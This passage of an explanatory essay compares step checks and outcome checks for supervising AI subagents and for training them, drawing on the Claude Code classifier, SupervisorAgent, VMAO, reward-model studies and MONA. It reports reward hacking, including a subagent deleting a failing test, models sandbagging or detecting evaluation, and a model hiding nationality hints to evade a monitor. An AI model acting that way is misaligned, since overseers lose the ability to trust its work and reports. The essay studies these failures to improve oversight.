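A supervisor can also review a subagent's plan before the subagent acts. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude can't edit files until an engineer accepts its plan. As Anthropic points out, changing course at this stage only means editing a document. The documentation for WorkBuddy, another agent product, describes a lead agent that either approves its team members' plans or rejects them, in which case the members have to revise and resubmit them. The orchestrator in *Magentic-UI* (2025) needs the user's approval again whenever it makes a new plan.

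People seem to examine plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This doesn't prove that plan reviews catch more mistakes, since most single actions are probably harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. But a plan shows the reviewer where the work is heading, which is hard to see from one command.

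An agent can depart from an approved plan. Magentic-One's agents don't have to follow their plan exactly. The subagent repairing the invoice code deleted the test only after its edits had failed, so it could have submitted a sensible plan to find the fault, edit the code and run the tests. Anthropic suggests that organisations measure how often the finished code matches the plan.

Approval must also involve a real review, which Claude Code's agent teams no longer require. In the earlier version Osmani describes in *Claude Code Swarms*, the lead itself had to approve a teammate's plan.

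### The micromanagement objection

An orchestrator that reads every step loses much of the benefit of delegating, including the space saved in its context window. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers supervising agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, hated "babysitting approval prompts". A commenter on Ought's essay suggested that people have limited capacity for supervision and might do better to use it to specify the outcome.

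Constant checking can also make the checker careless. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but this wouldn't explain why they refused less often later in a session.

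Supporters of step checks can reply that the orchestrator can leave the checking to a separate agent or program, which interrupts only when it finds a problem. In auto mode, Claude Code automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and ordinary edits inside the project. A separate classifier model judges most other actions before they run. Its quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

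The classifier also works inside subagents, where the orchestrator's instruction looks to it like a message from the user. Even a task the user never wanted therefore appears to have the user's approval. To address this, Anthropic has the classifier examine each assignment before the subagent receives it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and attaches a warning to the result if it finds a problem. The orchestrator benefits from these checks without reading the steps itself.

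The classifier did much better than the testers on the commands from the study, blocking 89% of them. But it checks for actions that are dangerous or that the user didn't authorise, not for bad work. If the subagent had rewritten the invoice test to always pass, the change would have counted as an ordinary edit inside the project, and the classifier wouldn't have examined it before it took effect.

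### Judging the checker

If the checks are delegated, someone still has to test how well the checker works. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The classifier's first pass alone would have missed fewer of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

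Anthropic later asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for attacks the classifier would miss. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Developers can test a checker on a set of known cases, which takes less work than reading every step. This is practical for dangerous commands, which a person can usually recognise if they have time to look. It is much harder for forecasting and theoretical research, where Stuhlmüller and Byun thought supervising the reasoning would help most. They imagine an evaluator inside the system that finds errors and fixes them "before they matter". To test that evaluator, someone would have to decide which steps contained errors, often with no way to find out whether the final answer was right.

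## The case for letting the task decide where to check

The best examples for outcome checks are jobs such as writing a compiler or a mathematical proof, while those for step checks include sending emails and reviewing medical evidence. One response is that no single design suits every task, so an orchestrator should look at the job before deciding where to check.

In the 1970s, economists and organisation theorists worked out when a manager should watch employees at work and when to judge them by results. Part of their answer also applies to orchestrators.

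### Ouchi's two questions

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, described a company's parts division where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses that stored and shipped those items employed about 1,400. Ouchi explained the difference by how each group could be supervised. Purchasers could invite competing bids, so their manager only needed to check that they had kept costs down and didn't have to study how manufacturers made the parts. Picking an order off the shelves had no market price, so foremen watched people work and confirmed what they saw with a daily record of output.

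The numbers illustrate this idea but don't prove it. Moving boxes takes more people than placing orders, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff than of the warehouse staff.

Ouchi then asked whether the supervisor of any given job can measure the result and whether they understand how the work produces it. The table gives his answers and examples, with a comparable agent task added to each.

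| Can the supervisor measure the result? | Does the supervisor understand the process? | What to check | Ouchi's example | Comparable agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Steps or results | Apollo Moon programme | Moving a live customer database to a new system |
| Yes | No | Results | Fashion boutique | Making a slow program run faster |
| No | Yes | Steps | Tin-can factory | Assessing medical studies against a written checklist |
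| No | No | Neither | Research laboratory | Proposing which scientific questions to pursue |

Nobody can write down rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can count each buyer's sales and leftover stock. Similarly, an orchestrator may not know how to speed up a program, but it can time the new version and test that it still works. In the tin-can factory, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right procedure knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Likewise, an orchestrator can check whether a subagent applied each item on a checklist, even if it can't tell whether the final verdict is right.

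Both kinds of check were possible for the Moon landings. Ouchi's general advice in such cases is to use the cheaper one, but a single failure would have been so damaging that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. The choice therefore also depends on how much damage a failure would do, which the table leaves out. A designer can sometimes reduce that damage. For example, if the subagent moves a copy of the database instead of the live one, the orchestrator can wait until the end and compare the records.

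The research laboratory is the hardest case, because a discovery's value may not be clear for decades and nobody can specify the steps that lead to one. Ouchi thought that such organisations rely on choosing people whose training has given them the right skills and values. The equivalent for an orchestrator would be to pick a model with a good record and trust it. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that open-ended research requires either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight. But they also cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests, or recognised that someone was evaluating them. Good test results may therefore be weaker evidence of a model's values than a career is of a scientist's.

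Most jobs need more than one kind of check, as the warehouse did. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring output were not substitutes for each other. Ouchi also described how organisations limit supervision by writing a fairly small set of rules to cover perhaps 90% of events and leaving the rest to a superior. Selective checks work on the same principle.

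### What extra information is worth

Suppose that an employer can't see how hard someone works, only a result that also depends on luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out exactly when the employer can write a better contract by using a further signal, such as a supervisor's report. The signal helps if it carries information about the person's effort that the result doesn't already contain. If *x* is the result, *y* the signal and *a* the effort, the signal is worthless when the probability of observing both can be split into two parts:

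*P(x, y | a)* = *g(x, y)* × *h(x, a)*

Effort appears only in the second part, which doesn't contain the signal, so once the employer knows the result, the signal is equally likely whether the person worked hard or not.

An orchestrator can apply the same test to a subagent's steps, looking for care instead of effort. If careful and careless subagents both open about ten files before their tests pass, the number of files doesn't help the orchestrator tell them apart. But if, among subagents whose tests pass, 20% of the careless ones and only 2% of the careful ones have deleted a test, then seeing a deletion multiplies the odds that the subagent was careless by ten.

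If the orchestrator has found the deletion by comparing the files before and after the work, watching the command adds nothing to its judgment of the subagent, though it would still let the orchestrator intervene sooner. Holmström's model leaves out that benefit because it is about what to pay people once the work is over.

### How checking changes the work

So far, we have assumed that the supervisor's choice of check doesn't affect how people divide their time. Holmström later dropped that assumption. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he described moving from narrow models of performance pay to models of employees with several tasks.

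Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that a fixed wage can be the right choice "even when good, objective output measures are available". The usual illustration is a teacher who divides the week between preparing pupils for an exam and teaching them to write well. A bonus for exam results gives the teacher a reason to move hours from writing to exam practice, and a teacher who responds more strongly to incentives will move more hours. Exam results may then rise while the pupils' education gets worse.

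A subagent has a limited number of steps. If an orchestrator keeps returning work until the tests pass, the subagent is likely to spend its remaining steps on passing them and neglect anything they don't cover, such as readable code. Step checks can cause the same problem. If a checker requires a written justification for every edit, the subagent will write justifications whether or not the edits improve.

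*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2002) identifies a different drawback of observing what someone does. Its model concerns experts, such as fund managers, who want their clients to think they are good. In the main example, good and bad managers are equally common, and the market is equally likely to have changed or stayed the same. A good manager always notices a change, but when nothing has changed, their impression is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's impression is always a coin toss. The manager then acts as if the market has or hasn't changed, and the client gains if that is correct.

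If the client sees only whether the decision paid off, managers do best by following their own impressions. They are right 5/8 of the time. Now suppose that the client also sees the decision itself, and expects managers to follow their impressions. The client would draw these conclusions:

| Manager's action | Market changed | Market as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if the market has changed | 2/3 chance of being good | 1/2 chance of being good |
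| Acts as if nothing has changed | No chance of being good | 1/2 chance of being good |

Acting as if the market has changed never makes a manager look worse and sometimes makes them look better, so even managers who think it hasn't changed have a reason to act that way. Managers stop acting honestly on their beliefs and all take the same action. They are then right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about which managers are good.

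Prat also found that seeing actions is safer when the client is more likely to see the results too, because a manager who only pretends to have spotted a change is more likely to be caught. This weakens the case for step checks where nobody can judge the results, which is where their supporters most want them. Ouchi's tin-can factory suggests that step checks are still safe there if the supervisor knows what the right steps are, because an impressive but wrong step then gains nothing. A review that follows a written checklist meets that condition, but a long-range forecast doesn't, so a forecaster whose every step is visible might choose the method that looks cleverest.

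### Where subagents differ from employees

These economic models describe people who dislike effort, want money or hope to keep their jobs. An orchestrator doesn't pay a subagent, and a live run doesn't change the subagent's underlying model. Incentive theory therefore applies more directly to training than to supervision.

Subagents are also easier to monitor than people. Ouchi warned that close monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy and makes them less committed, so that they need even closer monitoring. A program can record every tool call a subagent makes without provoking resentment. But observation may still affect a subagent's behaviour, because some models can tell when they are being evaluated.

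Some of the problems also occur with models, but for different reasons. A model trained with rewards for passing tests may favour the tests during a run, even without the offer of a bonus. A checker that rejects unfamiliar steps will leave only familiar ones, which produces conformity even without a worried employee. Tomašev and colleagues add that models tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them, so a subagent may not challenge a bad assignment. They compare this to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where large differences in rank and experience stop people from speaking up.

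The theory also overestimates supervisors. In Holmström's model, more information never hurts, because the employer understands it perfectly and gets it for free. An orchestrator uses compute and context on every step it reads, and Setia and colleagues' experiment suggested that a persuasive commentary may mislead a judge. Ouchi's questions and Holmström's test still apply, because they depend on what a supervisor can know, not on what motivates the worker. But a check has to add enough information to justify the compute and context it uses and the risk that it will mislead.

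### Continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues build on contingency theory, the view in management research that the best structure for an organisation depends on its circumstances. They apply this to AI agents, arguing that the amount of oversight should vary with the task and change as the work goes on. In their view, fixed verification procedures suit stable conditions, but in uncertain ones agents should call for human help when a problem arises instead of waiting for a planned checkpoint.

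Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or event-triggered. For the subagent repairing the invoice code, continuous monitoring would mean checking all 20 steps. Periodic monitoring might mean checking after every fifth step, and event-triggered monitoring might mean checking whenever the subagent deletes a file.

Periodic checks are certain to happen but often come late. If the orchestrator checks every *k* steps and a mistake is equally likely at any step, the subagent takes an average of (*k* − 1)/2 more steps before the next check, or 3.5 steps when *k* is 8. An event-triggered check can happen immediately after a mistake, but it may never happen if the mistake doesn't trigger it.

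Tomašev and colleagues don't say which of these suits which task. They give fuller advice on whether to monitor the process or only the outcome. They accept that process monitoring uses more resources, but consider it essential for critical or long-running tasks, and for those where the method matters as much as the result. The orchestrator and subagent should agree on the monitoring before work starts, including how often the subagent will report. They could skip these arrangements for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, where making them might use more resources than the task is worth.

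The paper proposes that the response to a problem should depend on whether its effects can be undone. If they can, the orchestrator can reassign the work automatically. If they can't, and the task is critical, it should stop the work immediately or call a person. Oversensitive triggers could send a task back and forth between agents, so the paper also suggests a waiting period before another reassignment. It doesn't test whether a system that followed these proposals would make fewer mistakes.

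### How SupervisorAgent chooses its moments

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built and tested a system that decides when to check as the work proceeds. A separate supervising agent, called SupervisorAgent, watches a team of agents but leaves most of their steps alone. Asking a language model to examine every step would be too expensive, so an ordinary program first filters them. For each step:

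1. The software records the agent's reasoning, its tool call, the observation that came back and any error.
2. The filter looks for an error, then for signs of inefficiency, then for an observation that is too long. It stops at the first one it finds.
3. If it finds none of these, the agent carries on and the supervisor never sees the step.
4. Otherwise, the software sends the supervisor information about the situation, and the supervisor chooses from a short list of actions.
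5. The software carries out the chosen action, usually by changing the observation that the agent will read next.

The supervisor always receives the agent's name, the team's overall task, the agent's own task, a record of its recent steps and a summary of the latest one. The table shows what varies with the trigger, with the settings for the GAIA benchmark.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Extra information | Actions allowed |
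|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A tool or piece of code fails, except for minor failures the agent can handle | None | Correct the observation, give guidance or run a verification |
| Inefficiency | Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | A record of all the agents' interactions | Approve or give guidance |
| Excessive length | An observation of more than 3,000 characters | None | Correct the observation |

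The supervisor can correct an observation by replacing it with a cleaned-up version, or give guidance by adding a hint to the end of the original. To verify something, it sends a question to another agent, which can consult outside sources and report back. The supervisor can give guidance at most twice per assignment, so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop itself. It is also triggered when a subagent finishes, and condenses the subagent's report before the managing agent reads it.

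The system is partly periodic because it checks every eighth step. Under the supervisor's instructions, this flag isn't proof of a problem, since paging through a long table may be the only way to read it. The supervisor can choose "approve" in such cases. All these checks happen after the step has run, so SupervisorAgent can correct an agent's course but can't stop a harmful command from running.

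### Fewer tokens and the same score

Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, an open-source agent framework, and ran every agent on GPT-4.1. They measured accuracy on GAIA's three difficulty levels and counted the tokens used, including the supervisor's own.

| GAIA tasks | Accuracy without supervisor | Accuracy with supervisor | Tokens per task without | Tokens per task with | Change in tokens |
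|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.91% | 50.91% | 528,000 | 371,000 | −29.68% |
| Level 1 | 62.26% | 62.26% | 299,000 | 258,000 | −13.48% |
| Level 2 | 53.49% | 51.16% | 620,000 | 405,000 | −34.64% |
| Level 3 | 19.23% | 26.92% | 691,000 | 489,000 | −29.23% |

The percentages imply that the supervised team solved two fewer tasks at level 2 and two more at level 3. These differences are too small to show that supervision helps with hard tasks or hurts with moderate ones. The saving in tokens is much clearer, but the average task took 321 seconds with supervision instead of 234.

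Most of the extra time, and about half of the saving, came from shortening long observations. When Lin and colleagues turned this off, the saving fell to 15.96% and the system took about as long as the unsupervised team. Accuracy fell to 47.88% without error correction and to 48.48% without guidance. They conclude that both are necessary for reliable performance, but these drops are about five and four tasks out of 165 and could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a selective supervisor can produce a saving without making the team noticeably less accurate, but it provides little evidence that the supervisor finds mistakes.

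Supervision also didn't always reduce token use. Lin and colleagues tested SupervisorAgent with AWorld, a framework with its own optional checking agent, on 30 GAIA tasks that use especially many tokens. AWorld solved 7 tasks with no checker, 9 with its own checker and 11 with SupervisorAgent. SupervisorAgent used 37% fewer tokens than AWorld's checker, but 45% more than no checker. In this version, the agent had instructions to call the supervisor at certain phases of the work, so the filter didn't choose when to check.

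A supervisor that shortens what an agent reads in order to prevent mistakes can also cause them. Lin and colleagues found that material that looks useless, such as a web page's formatting code or a sign that text has been cut off, can help an agent decide what to do next. When observations are extremely long, the supervisor could also leave out important details or invent new ones.

### Checks between rounds

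An orchestrator can also check at natural breaks in the work. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a system that checks results after each round. It splits a complex question into smaller ones, notes which depend on the answers to others, and writes criteria for a complete answer to each. Agents then work on up to three questions at a time.

At the end of the round, a stronger model marks each answer complete, partial or incomplete, lists what is missing and notes any contradictions. The system keeps the complete answers, retries the others and can add new questions to fill gaps. It stops when 80% of the questions have complete answers, or when its confidence in a smaller number is high enough. It also stops if a round brings less than 5% improvement, or when it reaches three rounds or a million tokens. In one example, two of five answers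 were complete after the first round. The second round added two questions and brought the total to six of seven, which was enough for the system to write its final answer.

The researchers tested VMAO on 25 market research questions, with scores from 1 to 5:

| System | Completeness | Source quality | Tokens per question | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 |
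| Fixed sequence of agents, no verifier | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 |
| VMAO | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 |

The gain over a single agent was largest on broad strategic questions, where completeness rose from 2.8 to 4.3. It was smallest on questions about company performance, which often had an obvious data source. This fits the idea that checks help more when the work is harder to plan in advance.

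It isn't clear how much the verifier contributed. VMAO also planned its work differently and used far more tokens than the other systems, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it without the verifier. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the verifier and the first judge of the results, so the system may have produced answers that suited that judge. Human experts reviewed the scores but changed fewer than 15% of them. More than three-quarters of the runs ended because they reached a limit on rounds or tokens, or because progress had slowed.

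The verifier also checks only whether an answer is complete. It can confirm that the answer contains a claim and cites a source, but not that the claim is correct. If the planner asks the wrong question, the verifier may accept a thorough, well-sourced answer to it.

### Checks before a change becomes permanent

Another option is to check when a mistake would start to have lasting effects. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used AI agents to build and run a healthcare company's platform for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. She couldn't review the code line by line, so she worked out other controls by trial and error over several months.

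She approved the general approach to each feature before an agent wrote it. The code then went through tests and a review by a separate agent, and she tried the result on a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. She also decided which lessons the agents could save. Each new session began by reading the saved lessons, so one bad lesson could have affected all later work.

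Ferris and Bonilla conclude that she exercised control mainly where an agent's output became permanent or had practical consequences. An orchestrator could apply the same principle by leaving subagents alone in their own copies of a project and checking carefully before merging their work. But the gatekeeper here was a person who knew what the company needed and could tell whether a page worked. The study doesn't show that an orchestrator would do the job as well, or that her method led to fewer defects than another would have.

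Her automated checks often failed where she couldn't see the result for herself. Several monitors confirmed that parts of the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and no one received a warning. A report left checks that hadn't returned a result out of its pass rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the company's operations. A well-placed check can still examine the wrong thing, and if it has the power to act, it can cause damage by responding to a false alarm.

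### Mistakes that set off no alarm

Selective checks depend on someone knowing in advance what trouble will look like. Suppose that SupervisorAgent, with its GAIA settings, had watched the subagent that deleted the invoice test, and that the deletion came at step 18. The command wouldn't trigger a check, because it raises no error, isn't the fifth identical command in a row, and returns hardly any text. The periodic checks fall at steps 8 and 16, and the next would come at step 24, after the subagent has finished. The supervisor then condenses the subagent's report, which says that all tests pass. The deletion goes through unless errors from the earlier failed repairs bring the supervisor in sooner and its guidance leads to a real repair.

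One of Lin and colleagues' examples contains a similar mistake. The task was to identify the brand of some dog harnesses in a photo, find a story on the company's website from a particular date, and name the meat it mentioned. The unsupervised team paged through a website, tried archived copies and social media, and gave up. The supervised team was also paging through a website when the supervisor told it to search for the story directly, and it then found the correct answer, bacon.

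Lin and colleagues blame the first team's failure on paging. But that team was searching the RC Pets website, and the story was on the website of a different brand, Ruffwear. The supervised team was already on the right website when the supervisor stepped in. When the first team chose the wrong brand, this produced no error message, repeated action or overlong text, and everything that followed was a reasonable search in the wrong place. A periodic check could have caught the mistake only if the supervisor had thought to question the brand.

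Such gaps can lower the success rate considerably. In the earlier calculation about mistakes that spread, a checker that read all 20 steps raised the success rate from 36% to 82%. If a filter passes only half of the mistakes to the same checker, the rate rises only to 54%. The filter saves most of the reading when mistakes are rare, but it gives up more than half of the improvement.

This problem could grow as models get better. Lin and colleagues noticed that a weaker model set off the error trigger more often, through basic failures such as badly formatted tool calls. They warn that stronger models may trigger supervision too rarely because the filter can miss their subtler errors in logic. GPT-4.1 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a filter tuned to its failures may now trigger supervision much less often.

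A task can also change category during the work. The invoice repair begins as a job with a measurable result, which in Ouchi's table calls for an outcome check. Once the subagent deletes the test, the measurement no longer shows what the orchestrator thinks it shows. Choosing a check at the start isn't enough if the subagent can later tamper with the conditions that justified the choice.

When a filter flags nothing, the work may be going well, the mistakes may be of a kind it can't detect, or the filter may have stopped working. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study dealt with this by recreating known failures to see whether her tests caught them. Developers could test a filter in the same way, though they can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. Random audits of steps the filter didn't flag could help find the rest.

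## Whether feedback on steps trains better agents than feedback on outcomes

Random audits can find some of the mistakes that a filter misses, but it would be better if subagents made fewer mistakes. How many they make depends largely on training, where developers also have to choose between judging steps and judging results.

### One score or many

Suppose that an agent in training makes an attempt of *H* steps. At step *h* the agent is in a state *s(h)*, which describes its situation, and takes an action *a(h)*. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write the two kinds of training record like this:

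- Outcome feedback: *s(1), a(1), s(2), a(2), …, s(H), a(H), R*
- Step feedback: *s(1), a(1), r(1), s(2), a(2), r(2), …, s(H), a(H), r(H)*

A process reward model predicts the score *r(h)* for each step, and an outcome reward model predicts the sum of those scores, *R*, as a single score for the whole trajectory.

With outcome feedback, the training program has to divide credit among the steps. A simple method is to run several attempts at the same task and compare each score with the average. Suppose eight subagents try to repair the invoice code, and each scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If four pass, the average is 0.5, so every step in a passing attempt gets +0.5 and every step in a failing attempt gets −0.5.

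Outcome feedback is crude, because it gives a pointless search in a passing attempt the same credit as the edit that fixed the code. Over many attempts, the pointless search turns up about equally often in passes and failures, so the failures cancel the credit it gets from the passes. But deleting the failing test does lead to passes, so training reinforces it. A score for each step could penalise the deletion, provided whoever assigns the scores recognises what is wrong with it.

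### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first careful comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems whose answers are all whole numbers.

For outcome feedback, the researchers had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those with the right final answer and repeated the process. For step feedback, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. They also built an outcome reward model and a process reward model. They trained the process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake.

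On the test problems, each trained model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The last column of the table shows what share of the solutions with the right final answer contained at least one wrong step.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
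| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

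Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was worse. One solution correctly concluded that a man needed 12 face masks after stating that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The reasoning figures are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% rate of faulty reasoning would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a fault, and 22.8% if only one did.

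The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for whether each solution reached the right answer, yet its scores agreed with human judgments of individual steps 85% of the time and with right-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When they used the model's scores as rewards, without any human solutions, the rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

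They warn that this result may not carry over to other work. In mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. In other tasks a bad step can improve the measured result, as with the deleted test or an agent that manipulates a customer to raise a satisfaction rating.

### A better judge of mathematical solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step feedback, using a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems, from the MATH benchmark. They trained reward models to pick the best of the model's many attempts at each problem, then counted how often the chosen attempt had the right answer. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions.

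Human labellers judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step could give a long solution a low score. Choosing the solution with the highest score solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

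These two reward models had learned from different material. The researchers had deliberately shown labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, while the outcome model's training set was about ten times as large and had no such selection. So they ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Three small reward models learned from identical solutions with different labels:

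- a judgment of each step by the large model, up to the first mistake
- a single judgment by the large model of whether the whole solution was sound
- a check of whether the final answer matched the correct one

The step labels worked best at every size of training set, followed by the large model's judgments of whole solutions and then the check of final answers. The last two are both forms of outcome feedback, so the size of the step labels' advantage depends on which one they are compared with. Checking final answers gives full marks to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues thought that MATH might exaggerate this weakness. They considered the judgment of whole solutions the more relevant baseline but invited readers to decide for themselves.

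The advantage of step feedback depends on which outcome check it is compared with. Some of its lead over final-answer checking came from labels that identified bad reasoning, which a stricter outcome check could also provide. The rest seems to come from knowing where a solution went wrong.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model trained largely with feedback on outcomes. For mathematics and similar problems, fixed rules checked whether the answer was right and in the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model began to check and reconsider its own work during this training, although no one had scored those steps.

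DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists DeepSeek's reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into small steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also argued that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the agent learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The scoring model would then need repeated retraining to stay useful.

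The last objection applies to any learned scorer, including an outcome reward model. DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models for reasoning problems too and used rules instead, because a learned model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. It acknowledged that a reliable reward is hard to construct for some tasks, and R1 improved little on its predecessor in software engineering.

Agents avoid one of these problems because a tool call is a natural unit to score, but judging whether the call was a good idea can still be hard. DeepSeek reported that its attempt to use a process reward model failed during development, but this doesn't show whether a better model would have helped.

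### Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on outcome feedback doesn't need vastly more data than training on step feedback, even though a single score for 20 steps carries less information than 20 scores.

Their method starts with *N* trajectories from an existing agent, each with only a total score. It then looks for a rule that gives every step a score, so that the step scores in each trajectory add up as closely as possible to the known total. A developer can use that rule to train a new agent as if step feedback had been available all along. The theorem limits the error when the rule predicts the new agent's average total score. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error is no more than a constant times:

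*H*^(3/2) × √( *C* × log(*M*/*δ*) / *N* )

*M* is the number of candidate scoring rules, which must include the true one. *C* measures how well the data covers what the new agent does. For each action in each state, the ratio is the probability that the new agent gets there and takes that action, divided by the same probability for the old agent. *C* is the largest of these ratios. If the new agent runs a certain test in 40% of attempts and the old one ran it in 4%, the ratio is 10. If the old agent never ran it, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

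Earlier analyses suggested that outcome feedback needs coverage of whole trajectories, a much stronger requirement than coverage of individual steps. Suppose the old agent chooses at random between two actions at each of 20 steps. It takes each action half the time, but any particular sequence of 20 actions comes up about once in a million attempts.

The theorem needs coverage only of single actions for roughly the same reason that someone could work out a shop's prices from receipts that show only totals, given enough receipts with different combinations of goods. The rule's errors could cancel out in the old data, with an early step scored too high and a later one too low, but not cancel for the new agent. Jia and colleagues assume that what happens after a given state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so the old data combines many beginnings with many endings. Errors that cancel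 across all those combinations will also nearly cancel for a new agent that passes through the same states.

In this result, "roughly as easy" allows for factors that grow with the number of steps. Under the bound, a task twice as long needs eight times as many trajectories for the same accuracy, even if coverage stays the same. The theorem also concerns how much data is enough in principle, so a particular training method may still learn faster from step scores. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training methods.

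Coverage is a bigger problem for language models because their state is usually everything they have read and written so far. A model can then reach a particular state at step 20 only by taking exactly the same 19 steps before it. Covering actions becomes as hard as covering whole trajectories, and the guarantee is weak for either kind of feedback.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the total score is correct. If deleting a test earns full marks, the method will produce step scores that favour deleting tests.

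### MONA and the problem of flawed rewards

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied what happens when rewards are flawed. They focused on multi-step reward hacking, where an early action looks acceptable but makes it possible to cheat later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest total of:

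reward now + expected rewards later

Under MONA, it learns to maximise:

reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate, before seeing an action's results, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer already considers sensible. It gains nothing by setting up a later trick, because rewards from later steps never count towards earlier steps.

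One experiment closely resembles the invoice repair. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for writing valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of this reward but did much better on a separate set of thorough tests.

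Both versions received the same reward at each step. Step feedback alone didn't prevent the cheating, because ordinary training still passed credit for the second step back to the first. Preventing the cheating required stopping credit from passing back in this way.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

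The overseer must not base approval on results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval score, the hidden hints returned. The model being trained had learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy's decisions.

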